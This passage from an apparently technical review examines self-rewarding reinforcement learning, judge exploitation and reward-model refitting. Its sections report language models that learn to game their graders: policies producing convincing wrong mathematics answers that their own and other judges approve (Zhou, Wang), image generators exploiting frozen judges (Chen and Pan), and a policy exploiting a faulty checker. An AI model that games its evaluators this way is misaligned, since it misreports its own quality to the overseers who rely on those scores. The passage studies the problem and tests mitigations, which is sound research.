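| Measure | Start | Unit tests only, round 5 | With judging and repair, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Held-out MBPP | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| Training problems | | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Trained tokens per program | | about 180 | 95 |

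The adapter with the extra tasks had moved about 34 times as far from the original model as the other adapter, even though its KL penalty was stronger. Its programs had also shrunk from 185 tokens in the first round to 86 in the sixth. Over the same rounds, the share of training problems it solved rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, but its HumanEval score fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. It didn't get better at repair either, fixing 4 of 34 failed programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

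Batjargal and Tomuro call this *single-adapter policy drift*. They suspect that the adapter drifted towards the format of the extra exercises, some of which have single-letter answers. The drift is hard to dispute, but its harm to performance is not well established. The gap on HumanEval is about four problems, from one run of each condition. The baseline scored 79.6%, down from 81.6% a round earlier, so swings of this size occur without any extra tasks.

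The condition with extra tasks also received more updates, and no control run matched that number. The judging task had a twentieth of the repair task's weight, so the repair task probably contributed more to whatever went wrong. Over-approval could not have contributed, since unit tests supplied every reward. Singh and colleagues had improved a model's programs by using reinforcement learning to train it in both writing and judging, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters as much as the shared weights. Batjargal and Tomuro proposed separate adapters for the two roles on a common base model but did not test them.

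### How one wrong answer spreads to every problem

Majority-vote training can fail in a way similar to over-approval, even though it has no judge. It rewards the model for giving its own most common answer, so a model that gives the same answer to every problem gets the maximum reward. In experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more. Reinforcing the initial majority answer on each problem separately would explain wrong answers, but not why the number of problems matters.

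Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the threshold by the parameters that problems share. In the simplest version each problem has two possible answers, $+$ and $-$, and the model's leaning towards $+$ on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The number $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, while $v$ affects all of them, with strength $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. If $p = \sigma(z)$ is the probability of answering $+$, a majority vote over three samples pushes $z$ on average by

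$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is positive if the model leans towards $+$ and negative if it leans towards $-$. If one problem has a 60% chance of $+$ and another has a 60% chance of $-$, the pushes are $+0.048$ and $-0.048$, so they cancel in the shared parameter. If sampling noise then shifts both leanings by 0.1 towards $+$, the pushes become $+0.058$ and $-0.037$. They no longer cancel, and the shared parameter moves the model further towards $+$ on both problems.

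If the model is 90% sure of each answer, the pushes from the same shift become $+0.068$ and $-0.076$, which together move the shared parameter back. In this setup, a shared error grows only while the model is undecided, with $p$ between about 0.21 and 0.79.

Training also makes the model more decided, so the shared error has limited time to grow. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, whereas $v$ collects the signal from all of them. More problems therefore mean slower progress on each one and more time for the shared error. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

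$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big(F^*/F(a)\big)}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial noise, $a$ is the initial leaning on each problem, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the push at the edge of the undecided range. Simulations put the numerator at about 2.6 in effect. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, a 62% chance of the preferred answer, the formula gives roughly 510 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. Doubling $\lambda$ would cut it to about a quarter.

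In simulations well above the threshold, the model's reward rose to 0.999 while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near 80%. The worked example of a shared judge did not settle whether side effects between problems would add up or cancel. Ding's model gives a condition for each outcome.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Swapping the two halves always reverses the correct answer. One version of the network never collapsed. It scored the digits in both orders and subtracted one score from the other, which cancelled any shift common to all inputs. When Ding added a shared bias back in, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run failed. This is good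 evidence that the shared direction caused the failure in this network.

Adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across a batch stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network learned another rule that split the inputs evenly but was unrelated to the sums. Problems share many directions in a real network, so blocking one still lets the others grow.

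Shared weights may also help. If becoming surer of its answer to one problem makes the language model surer of its existing answers to others, it leaves the undecided range sooner. In Ding's model, enough of this coupling prevents collapse at any number of problems, but it protects the language model's current answers whether they are right or wrong.

The theory was less successful at forecasting collapse from measurements of the untrained network. Its best forecasts were right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time, and they usually understated the risk. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although its initial confidence implied that it would be safe. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so developers can't yet use the formula to work out how many problems are too many.

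## Exploiting a fixed judge versus altering a shared one

When a model's grades for its own work rise while the work gets worse, as in the *Soft-SVeRL* runs, the cause may be *exploitation* or *rewriting*. In exploitation, the policy learns to produce outputs that an unchanged judge scores too highly. In rewriting, training alters a shared judge, so the same output gets a different score. Freezing the judge prevents rewriting but not exploitation, so the best remedy depends on how much damage each one does.

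An experimenter can separate them by saving the judge and some outputs from before training. The saved judge then scores the new outputs, and the trained judge scores the saved ones. Suppose the judges approve wrong answers at these rates:

| | Judge from before training | Judge from after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from before training | 20% | 35% |
| Wrong answers from after training | 60% | 80% |

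In the first column, the judge stays the same and only the answers change, so exploitation accounts for 40 points. In the top row, only the judge changes, so rewriting accounts for 15. The remaining 5 points appear only when both change. An ordinary training log shows only the total rise from 20% to 80%.

### One image generator, four kinds of self-reward

Chen and Pan built their main experiment around this distinction. They used Scale-RAE, a model of about 3.9 billion parameters that generates and interprets images. It first produces a *latent*, a compressed numerical version of the image, which a decoder can turn into pixels. The judge takes the latent directly as input and rates how well it matches the prompt.

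Training changes only small adapters added to the language model. In the shared condition, the judge runs with these adapters, so it changes with every update. In the frozen condition, the judge runs without them. Both conditions train the same adapters, so they differ only in the weights the judge uses.

As a control, Chen and Pan also tested this choice with another kind of self-reward, computed by adding noise to a finished image and measuring how well the model can remove it. If any self-generated reward led to the same failure, this one should too. They ran each of the four combinations five times with different random seeds, with each run lasting 2,000 steps.

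For independent evidence, they used three models that predict which images people prefer: HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. They also tested the trained models on GenEval, which focuses on whether images show the requested objects, and on DPG-Bench, which checks images against detailed prompts. None of these supplied rewards in the four-way comparison. In the table, ranking accuracy (AUC) is the probability that the judge scores a good image above a bad one from a fixed set, as in the comparison of update schedules. Diversity is the variety of images a model produces for one prompt, relative to the original model's, which is set to 1.

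| Self-reward | Judge | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Judge's ranking accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | Frozen | −7.6 points | −3.0 points | 0.812, unchanged | 0.91 |
| Match with the prompt | Shared | −9.4 points | −3.9 points | 0.812 to 0.630 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | Frozen | −0.3 points | | | 0.60 |
| Noise removal | Shared | −0.2 points | | | 0.56 |

The top row shows exploitation alone, because its judge could not change. In all five runs, that judge's scores rose while the panel's fell. The images stayed varied and remained typical according to the original model's probabilities, but they followed the prompt less closely. In one example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck became a van.

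Three human annotators, who did not know which model had made which image, compared outputs for 100 prompts. When they had a preference about which image better matched the prompt, they chose the original model's over the frozen-judge policy's 67.9% of the time and over the shared-judge policy's 74.1% of the time. They had no clear preference on rendering quality. They complained most often about actions, poses and spatial relations.

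Because the set of images is fixed, any change in accuracy on it comes from a change in the judge. The frozen judge's accuracy therefore stays at 0.812. With shared weights, accuracy ended between 0.610 and 0.669 in the five runs. The shared judge did worst on near misses, where the bad image almost fits the prompt, with a median accuracy of 0.585. Sharing weights therefore damaged the judge's ability to rank images as well as raising its scores.

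It is less clear how much rewriting the judge adds to the damage. Training with the frozen judge alone produces about four-fifths of the GenEval loss seen with the shared judge. The remaining 1.8 points are weak evidence, because trained models in this study typically have a standard error of about one point on GenEval. Rewriting appears to account for a larger share of the drop in the panel's standardised score, which in a separate set of runs fell by 0.58 with the frozen judge and by 1.19 with the shared one.

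Chen and Pan's main statistical test measures divergence, meaning how far the self-reward rose relative to the panel's score. Divergence was larger in every one of the five shared runs than in any of the five frozen runs, which would happen by chance 1 time in 252. But the altered judge produced the self-reward in the shared runs, so some of the divergence may be a general rise in scores that did not change the rankings. The drop in ranking accuracy is therefore clearer evidence of harm.

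### Accurate on old images, unreliable on new ones

The frozen judge also became less reliable on the policy's current images. Chen and Pan found that the median rank correlation between its scores and the panel's on these images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the run. The judge's accuracy on the saved images could not change, so a developer who tested it only on those would have seen no problem.

Some of this fall in correlation may occur because a policy that has learned to score highly may produce images with similar scores, and correlations shrink when scores vary less. That wouldn't make the judge any more useful, because GRPO learns from the differences between scores in a group, and by then those differences had little to do with what the panel preferred.

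Retraining the judge on its own labels for new images did not solve this. Each retraining restored less of the agreement than the one before, and agreement fell again within every round. This part of the study used three seeds instead of five.

### Locking the judge and adding outside scores

The repair treats the two problems separately. To limit rewriting, it uses the earlier schedule, in which the judge follows the policy for 250 steps and then stays fixed. This *locked* judge removed 89% of the extra divergence that sharing caused, but the panel's score still fell by 0.54, about as much as with a judge frozen from the start.

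The panel's scores replace the judge's for a small share of the images, to counter the remaining exploitation. The code puts both sets of scores on a common scale by ranking each image against the original model's outputs. An image that scores higher than 84% of those outputs gets a reward of about 1, because about 84% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.

| Share of images with outside scores | Change in panel score, shared judge | Change in panel score, locked judge |
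|---|---|---|
| None | −1.19 | −0.54 |
| 1 in 64 | −0.98 | −0.36 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
| 1 in 4 | −0.27 | +0.14 |

Chen and Pan treat a fall of up to 0.17 as within the range of chance. Outside scores on one image in sixteen are enough to bring the fall within that range when the judge is locked, but one in four is not enough when the judge is shared. With a shared judge, the outside scores have to make up for changes to the judge as well as exploitation of it.

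Because the panel now supplies rewards, its score is no longer independent evidence, and the benchmarks matter more. The original model scored 0.495 on GenEval. Training with the locked judge alone lowered this to 0.449, but adding outside scores for 1/16 of the images raised it to 0.544. When the panel scored every image, GenEval reached only 0.515, although the panel's score rose by 1.39. The policy had probably begun to exploit the panel. More outside scores therefore don't always help if they all come from the same imperfect scorers.

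The full method chooses which images to send to the panel. After the lock, the code still scores each image with the policy's current weights, but only for monitoring. If the current weights rate an image much more highly than the locked judge does, the image may be benefiting from rewriting. When these gaps are unusually large across a group of twelve images, the panel scores the three with the largest gaps. This happens on about a quarter of the steps, so the panel scores about 1/16 of all images, as intended. The code also uses the panel's corrections to adjust the rewards of the other nine images according to their gaps.

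The fixed judge also rates several noisier versions of each image, which makes it harder for an image to score well because of a detail that noise would erase. With these additions, the GenEval score rose to 0.602 and the DPG-Bench score rose from 76.9 to 81.3. Using a separate 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to score every image gave 0.560 and 79.0. Choosing the images by their gaps instead of at random raised the GenEval score by 1.3 points.

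Chen and Pan also tested whether a KL penalty could do the same job without outside scores. They tried seven penalty strengths, and no run kept both a useful gain in self-reward and an acceptable panel score. However, every run used the shared judge, so the penalty had to limit changes to the judge as well as exploitation of it. The test doesn't show that a penalty would fail with a locked judge.

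The repair also worked on Show-o2, a smaller generator with a different architecture and a better starting score. Training with a locked judge alone lowered its GenEval score from 0.730 to 0.694, while the full method raised it to 0.792. Chen and Pan did not repeat the comparison of frozen and shared judges on Show-o2, so their evidence for separating exploiting a judge from rewriting it comes from only one model.

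Other work suggests that one in sixteen is not a general rule. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the reward program wrongly approved any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. To prevent the collapse, the researchers had to use a correct checker on every other step, and even then the policy kept producing the word. An error this easy to trigger needs much more frequent correction. The choice of examples matters in language models as well. According to the review, in one study of training without answer keys, getting correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers targeted the problems, but not if they picked them at random.

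### Convincing wrong answers in mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found strong exploitation in a language model that graded its own answers to school mathematics questions. To get many wrong answers to study, Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer questions from GSM8K in a format that left it almost no room to reason, which held its accuracy to about 21%.

In each training round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. A score of at least 0.5 counted as approval. DPO then trained the model to prefer approved answers over rejected answers to the same question. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training code used its results.

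On the 1,319 test questions, the approval rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The trained model's figures are averages over three seeds, and the gap between approval and accuracy varied by about one point across seeds.

To check for exploitation, Zhou used the judge from before training to score wrong answers produced before and after training. On 128 test questions, it approved 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. With Qwen3-8B the rate rose from 44% to 93%, and with Qwen3-14B from 60% to 89%. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. Since the judge was the same each time, the answers must have become more convincing. Length doesn't explain the change, because the wrong answers the judge approved after training were shorter on average than those it approved before.

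This is the first column of the table at the start of this section. Zhou doesn't report the top row, where the trained judge would score the old answers, so the study can't measure rewriting. But the unchanged judge already approves 89% of the wrong answers, so rewriting can explain little of the rise.

On the full test set, the share of wrong answers the judge approved rose from 65.1% to 90.6%, while the share of correct answers it approved stayed at about 96%. The difference between the two rates fell from 31 percentage points to 6. Gupta and Joshi explain that if a judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, the average reward for a right answer exceeds the average reward for a wrong one by exactly this difference. The benefit of a correct answer had therefore shrunk to about a fifth of what it was.

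A control run replaced the judge's verdicts with the exact-match check and left the data and the algorithm unchanged. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than one point. DPO training therefore doesn't make wrong answers more convincing unless it rewards the policy for convincing the judge.

The answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

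| Judge | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The transfer to Llama was much weaker than to the others, so some of what the policy learned probably works especially well on Qwen and Gemma. But even requiring all three judges to approve an answer let through more than half of the wrong ones. If the judges had erred independently, about 47% would have passed.

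Using the unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges approved from 41% to 73%. The share approved by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou's explanation is that each judge is more likely to approve an answer the more plausible it looks. If so, any rule for combining verdicts in which an extra approval can never cause a rejection will also favour plausible answers. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that one shared quality drives all the verdicts, but the results fit it.

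### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then tried to make the judge harder to convince. When told to solve the problem independently and reject the answer if unsure, the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. A stricter procedure required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before comparing the two answers, and to approve only if they matched. False approvals fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

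That figure comes from the smaller test set and amounts to about one wrong answer, but a larger test supports it. When the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the policy's answers, it approved 1.0% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

The procedure works because a false approval now requires a coincidence. The judge must make a mistake of its own and arrive at the same wrong number as the policy. If it reaches its answer independently, then

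$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{policy is wrong}) \;\le\; P(\text{judge is wrong} \mid \text{policy is wrong})$$

The judge solved about 93% of these problems, so it should approve at most about 7% of the wrong answers. Even if all its mistakes fell on questions that the policy also got wrong, the limit would be only about 9%. It actually approved 71.9%, so the instruction to solve the problem independently did not produce an independent check. Zhou concludes that the visible answer influenced the judge's solution. The judge may also have skipped the calculation, since nothing forced it to write one down.

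The test is unusually favourable to this procedure. Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning, so its answers were 20% accurate, while the same model acting as judge could solve 93% of the problems. In ordinary self-labelling, both the policy and its judge can reason, and they are more likely to reach the same wrong answer. Extra computation may also explain some of the benefit. In a later experiment with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, whereas the solving judge could write up to 2,048 and used its reasoning mode.

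Solving a problem before judging other solutions to it can make a weak judge worse. In a programming test without training, Zhou used a judge to select from 16 candidate programs per problem and measured the gap between its approval rate for the selected programs and the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge solved each problem first, the gap fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points for Qwen3-8B but rose from 58.8 to 63.7 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

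Zhou also used the solving judge's verdict as the training reward. Over three seeds, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, and the reward no longer trained the policy to be convincing. However, the policy's accuracy stayed essentially flat over two short rounds of training. The procedure needs final answers that a program can match, so it does not yet apply to essays or advice.

### How large the gap can become

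A judge can overstate accuracy only to the extent that the policy makes mistakes. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers the judge approves, and $f$ the share of wrong answers it approves. The approval rate is $at + (1-a)f$, and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap is largest when the judge approves everything. Zhou compared this limit, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gaps after training:

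| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

No experiment could contradict the limit when it is calculated from current accuracy, because an approval rate can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The limit gives the largest possible overstatement but doesn't show whether training will reach it. The gap can also be small even when the judge is poor. With reasoning allowed, it was under 9 points, yet the judge approved 54% of the wrong answers after training. That result comes from a single seed.

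On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, training did not lead the model to exploit the judge. The model already answered 89% of the questions correctly, which left few wrong answers for training to reinforce.

Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge with five seeds. In three of them, the approval rate rose by 16 to 21 points without any gain in accuracy, while in the other two it did not rise. Whether training produces convincing wrong answers therefore depends partly on chance. The problem did not occur in any of the three seeds where Zhou instead rewarded agreement with an independent solution, though in one of those it had not occurred with the ordinary judge either.

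### Exploitation when the policy shows its work

Zhou's main results depend on suppressed reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether exploitation also appears in models that write out their solutions. Wang gave Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters supervised training on worked GSM8K solutions, then trained them with GRPO on the verdicts of separate, frozen judges. Wang tried twelve combinations of policy and judge. Approval of held-out answers rose in all eleven for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points during training.

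Some of the wrong answers were nearly right. Asked for the total number of pictures three people drew, one policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters approved the solution.

One combination comes close to self-labelling with a frozen judge. The policy and the judge were both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, though the judge had extra training in following instructions. After 150 steps, the judge approved 99% of the policy's answers, up from 78%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. The gap between approval and accuracy was then 56 points, well above the 39 that Zhou's limit would allow based on the starting accuracy, because using that figure assumes training doesn't make the policy less accurate.

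The same policy's accuracy stayed at 61% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and rose by about 5 points with exact-match rewards. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with exact-match rewards, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. Across the twelve combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be exploited less. Size alone predicted this poorly, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers varied widely.

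### When the changing judge held out longer

Gupta and Joshi describe a contrasting case, in which a frozen judge was less safe than a shared one. The reward was *self-certainty*, which measures how confident the model is in its own output. The policy exploited a frozen version of the scorer after about 100 steps, but it did not exploit the version that used the current weights at any point in the 150-step run.

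A frozen scorer's weaknesses stay the same throughout training, whereas a scorer with changing weights may lose a weakness or develop a different one before the policy has fully learned to exploit it. That would explain the result, but the run lasted only 150 steps, and in other studies in the review, self-certainty rewards computed with the current weights collapsed when training continued for longer.

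## Keeping a separate preference model accurate as the policy changes

Updating the policy cannot change the weights of a separate judge, but it can change which outputs the judge has to score. This is how Chen and Pan's frozen judge became unreliable. If developers refit the judge during training, the policy also determines which outputs the judge learns from.

Developers can update a separate judge by collecting new labels on the policy's current outputs, reweighting the old labels, giving the judge the policy's internal state as input, or alternating between training the policy and training the judge. Each method still ties the judge to the policy in some way, and some bring back part of the weight sharing that a separate judge was supposed to avoid.

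### Why more of the original labels may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a fixed reward model can misdirect the policy's training even if the reward model was trained on unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's outputs. This happens because a reward model is usually too simple to reproduce people's preferences exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the outputs in the data, but a different approximation may be better for other outputs.

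Let $\pi_1$ be the starting policy, $\pi_i$ the current one, and $L^{\pi}(\phi)$ the reward model's average loss on comparisons of outputs from $\pi$. Unlimited data from $\pi_1$ leads to the parameters $\phi^\circ$ that minimise $L^{\pi_1}$, while the policy now needs the parameters $\phi^*$ that minimise $L^{\pi_i}$. By definition,

$$L^{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ) \ge L^{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$$

and more data from $\pi_1$ doesn't close the gap. If the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for both policies and the gap would disappear.

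A constructed example shows how far apart the two solutions can be. Suppose a policy writes short, medium and long answers. Labelers compare medium answers only with short or long ones, and they prefer the medium answer 80% of the time. The reward model has a single parameter $k$, the amount it adds to the score for each step up in length, so it predicts that the longer answer wins with probability $\sigma(k)$ in both kinds of comparison.

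The starting policy writes 45% short, 50% medium and 5% long answers, so nine out of ten comparisons are between a short and a medium answer. The longer answer wins $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the time, so the best value of $k$ is 1.05. Collecting more comparisons from this policy would not change that value.

Since this reward favours length, training makes the answers longer. Suppose the policy now writes 5% short, 50% medium and 45% long answers. Nine out of ten comparisons would then be between a medium and a long answer. The longer answer would win only 26% of the time, and the best $k$ would be $-1.05$. The fixed reward model still predicts that the longer answer wins 74% of the time, so it keeps rewarding length.

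### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model without collecting new labels. They use importance weighting, a standard statistical method that counts each old example more or less heavily according to how common it would be in new data. For a comparison with winner $w$ and loser $l$, the weight is

$$\frac{\pi_i(w)\,\pi_i(l)}{\pi_1(w)\,\pi_1(l)}$$

In the example, a comparison between a short and a medium answer gets a weight of $\frac{0.05}{0.45} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = \frac{1}{9}$, and one between a medium and a long answer gets 9. Of 1,000 old comparisons, the 900 between short and medium answers now count as 100, and the 100 between medium and long answers count as 900. The longer answer wins 26% of the weighted comparisons, so refitting the reward model gives $k = -1.05$, the right value for the current policy.

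The drawback is that most of the result now depends on 100 labels. The 1,000 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 123 unweighted ones, according to the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is each comparison's weight. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the old data contain no long answers, no weighting can recover people's opinion of them.

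Weights vary far more for real text. If training halves the probability of each of a response's 50 tokens, its ratio is about one in a quadrillion. In all their language-model experiments, the researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 and also capped the largest ones. This power turns one in a quadrillion into 0.97. It would also change the weights in the length example to 0.998 and 1.002, which would leave $k$ almost unchanged.

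The method still did well in tests. The researchers trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts and refitted the reward model after every 100,000 samples. A larger, 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people and evaluated the final policy. The policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO, 71.4% with one refit and 73.6% with two, averaged over three seeds. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and evaluator, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

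Reweighting probably didn't cause most of this gain. At each refit, the researchers also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, which gave the policy more freedom to change. In a comparison with one seed, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the new reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore didn't require changing the reward model. The comparison also didn't include refitting the reward model with equal weights, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the weights.

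Better evidence for reweighting comes from a small experiment with unflattened weights, in which the policy chose points on a plane. Ordinary PPO stopped improving early, while two reweighted refits of the preference model brought the policy close to the best point.

Ackermann and colleagues got better summaries by refitting every 100,000 samples than by refitting more often, every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect that the network PPO uses to estimate expected rewards needs time to become accurate again after each refit, when they reset it.

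They also compared their method with one that refits the reward model on the policy's newest outputs with synthetic labels, which doesn't help much if the labels are poor. In their implementation, the synthetic-label method won 57.1% of the summary comparisons, less than ordinary PPO, and its results varied widely between seeds.

### Collecting new labels on current outputs

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's current outputs, then refit the judge on those comparisons. Repeating this over several rounds is called *iterated RLHF*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested what to carry over from one round to the next.

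The policy was Pythia 410M, the reward models had 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled preferences in place of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the large model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and used it to train the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran nearly every variant with eight seeds.

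| What to carry over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the highest true scores, and sampling was slightly better than using the latest round |
| Reward models | Latest model only, average or lowest score across all models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
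| Policy's starting point | Original policy, a blend of earlier and later weights, or the latest policy | Restarting from the original policy was the most robust |

Refreshing the reward model reduced overoptimisation. With the first reward model, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence under all three ways of combining labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

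Pooling may have worked best mainly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had labels for four rounds of 1,000 instructions each, while the other two options kept the training set at its original size. Drawing the same total number of labels from all rounds was only slightly better than using only the latest labels, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than the mix of old and new outputs.

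Combining reward models helped more when the models were larger. By the fourth round, using the average or lowest score across all the 160-million-parameter models worked nearly as well as pooling the labels.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered because a damaged policy was hard to repair, even with a better preference model. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which left it fewer alternatives to learn from. Blending the weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoids the problem but discards what the policy learned in the previous round.

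Even a newly refitted judge became less accurate within its round. The researchers compared the full distributions of scores from the small and large reward models, not just the averages. The distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, fastest in the first round. New labels keep the judge accurate only near the outputs that people, or in this case the large model, have compared.

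### Letting the judge read the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model up to date with the policy without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers the policy computes for each token. They found that in the policy's deeper layers, responses with the same preference label have more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, so hidden states contain information about quality.

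A training step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the code saves the hidden states from its last layer.
2. The reward model reads each response and condenses it into a single vector. A small attention layer uses this vector to extract relevant information from the policy's hidden states, then the code blends the result with the original vector. The hidden states gain weight as training continues.
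3. A scoring layer turns the blended vector into a reward, and the policy trains on it.
4. The code takes the responses with the highest and lowest rewards in each group as winner and loser, and uses these pairs to train the attention and scoring layers. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

The last step also uses a loss that spreads out the scores in a group, because the rewards become nearly identical as the policy's responses become more alike. This loss standardises the scores, so it treats 2.00, 2.01 and 2.03 exactly like 0, 1 and 3 and can enlarge differences that are only noise. Huang and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average, but this requires the noise to have no consistent direction.

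R2M improved results when added to RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, it raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries with a smaller model, it raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

In control experiments, updating only the scoring layer on the judge's own labels, without hidden states, gave 31.0% on AlpacaEval. Adding hidden states without training the new layers gave 24.4%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, both worse than plain RLOO. The hidden states therefore seem to help only after the reward model has learned to use them.

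The reward model also became more accurate. Its accuracy on held-out preference pairs was 72.3% before the researchers added the new layers, 69.2% just after, and 78.6% at the end of training with Llama. This improvement is surprising because the model was trained on its own labels, though the best and worst responses in a group are presumably easier to rank correctly than two random ones.

R2M does not keep the judge fully separate from the policy. Its reward is $r_\phi(x, y, h_\theta(x, y))$, where $h_\theta$ stands for the policy's hidden states, so the score again depends on $\theta$. An update to the policy can change the score of a fixed response through this input, even if $\phi$ stays the same. The labels also come from the judge, so training has no outside reference for the scores.

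Huang and colleagues cite the higher rewards from the updated judge as a sign that it is well calibrated, but a judge that has become more lenient would also give higher rewards. The benchmark scores and the accuracy on held-out pairs are better evidence. They did not test whether the updated judge still gives the same scores to responses from early in training.

### Writing new criteria for each set of responses

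A judge can also stop being useful because the policy has learned to meet all of its criteria. If every response to a prompt is clear and relevant, criteria about clarity and relevance give them all the same score, and the policy learns nothing from that group under GRPO. *DynamicRubric*, a method from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, addresses this by writing new criteria for each set of responses (*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, 2026).

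The policy and the criteria writer start as copies of Qwen3-8B and then train separately. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt. The writer reads all of them and produces yes-or-no criteria, each with an importance from 1 to 5. A frozen verifier then checks every response against every criterion. If the criteria have importances of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets only the first and third gets a score of $7/10$.

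Training alternates between the two networks. While the policy stays fixed, the writer receives one reward for criteria that separate the policy's current responses. A criterion met by a share $v$ of the responses contributes $v(1-v)$ to an average weighted by importance. The contribution is 0.25 if four of eight responses meet the criterion, 0.11 if seven do, and 0 if all do.

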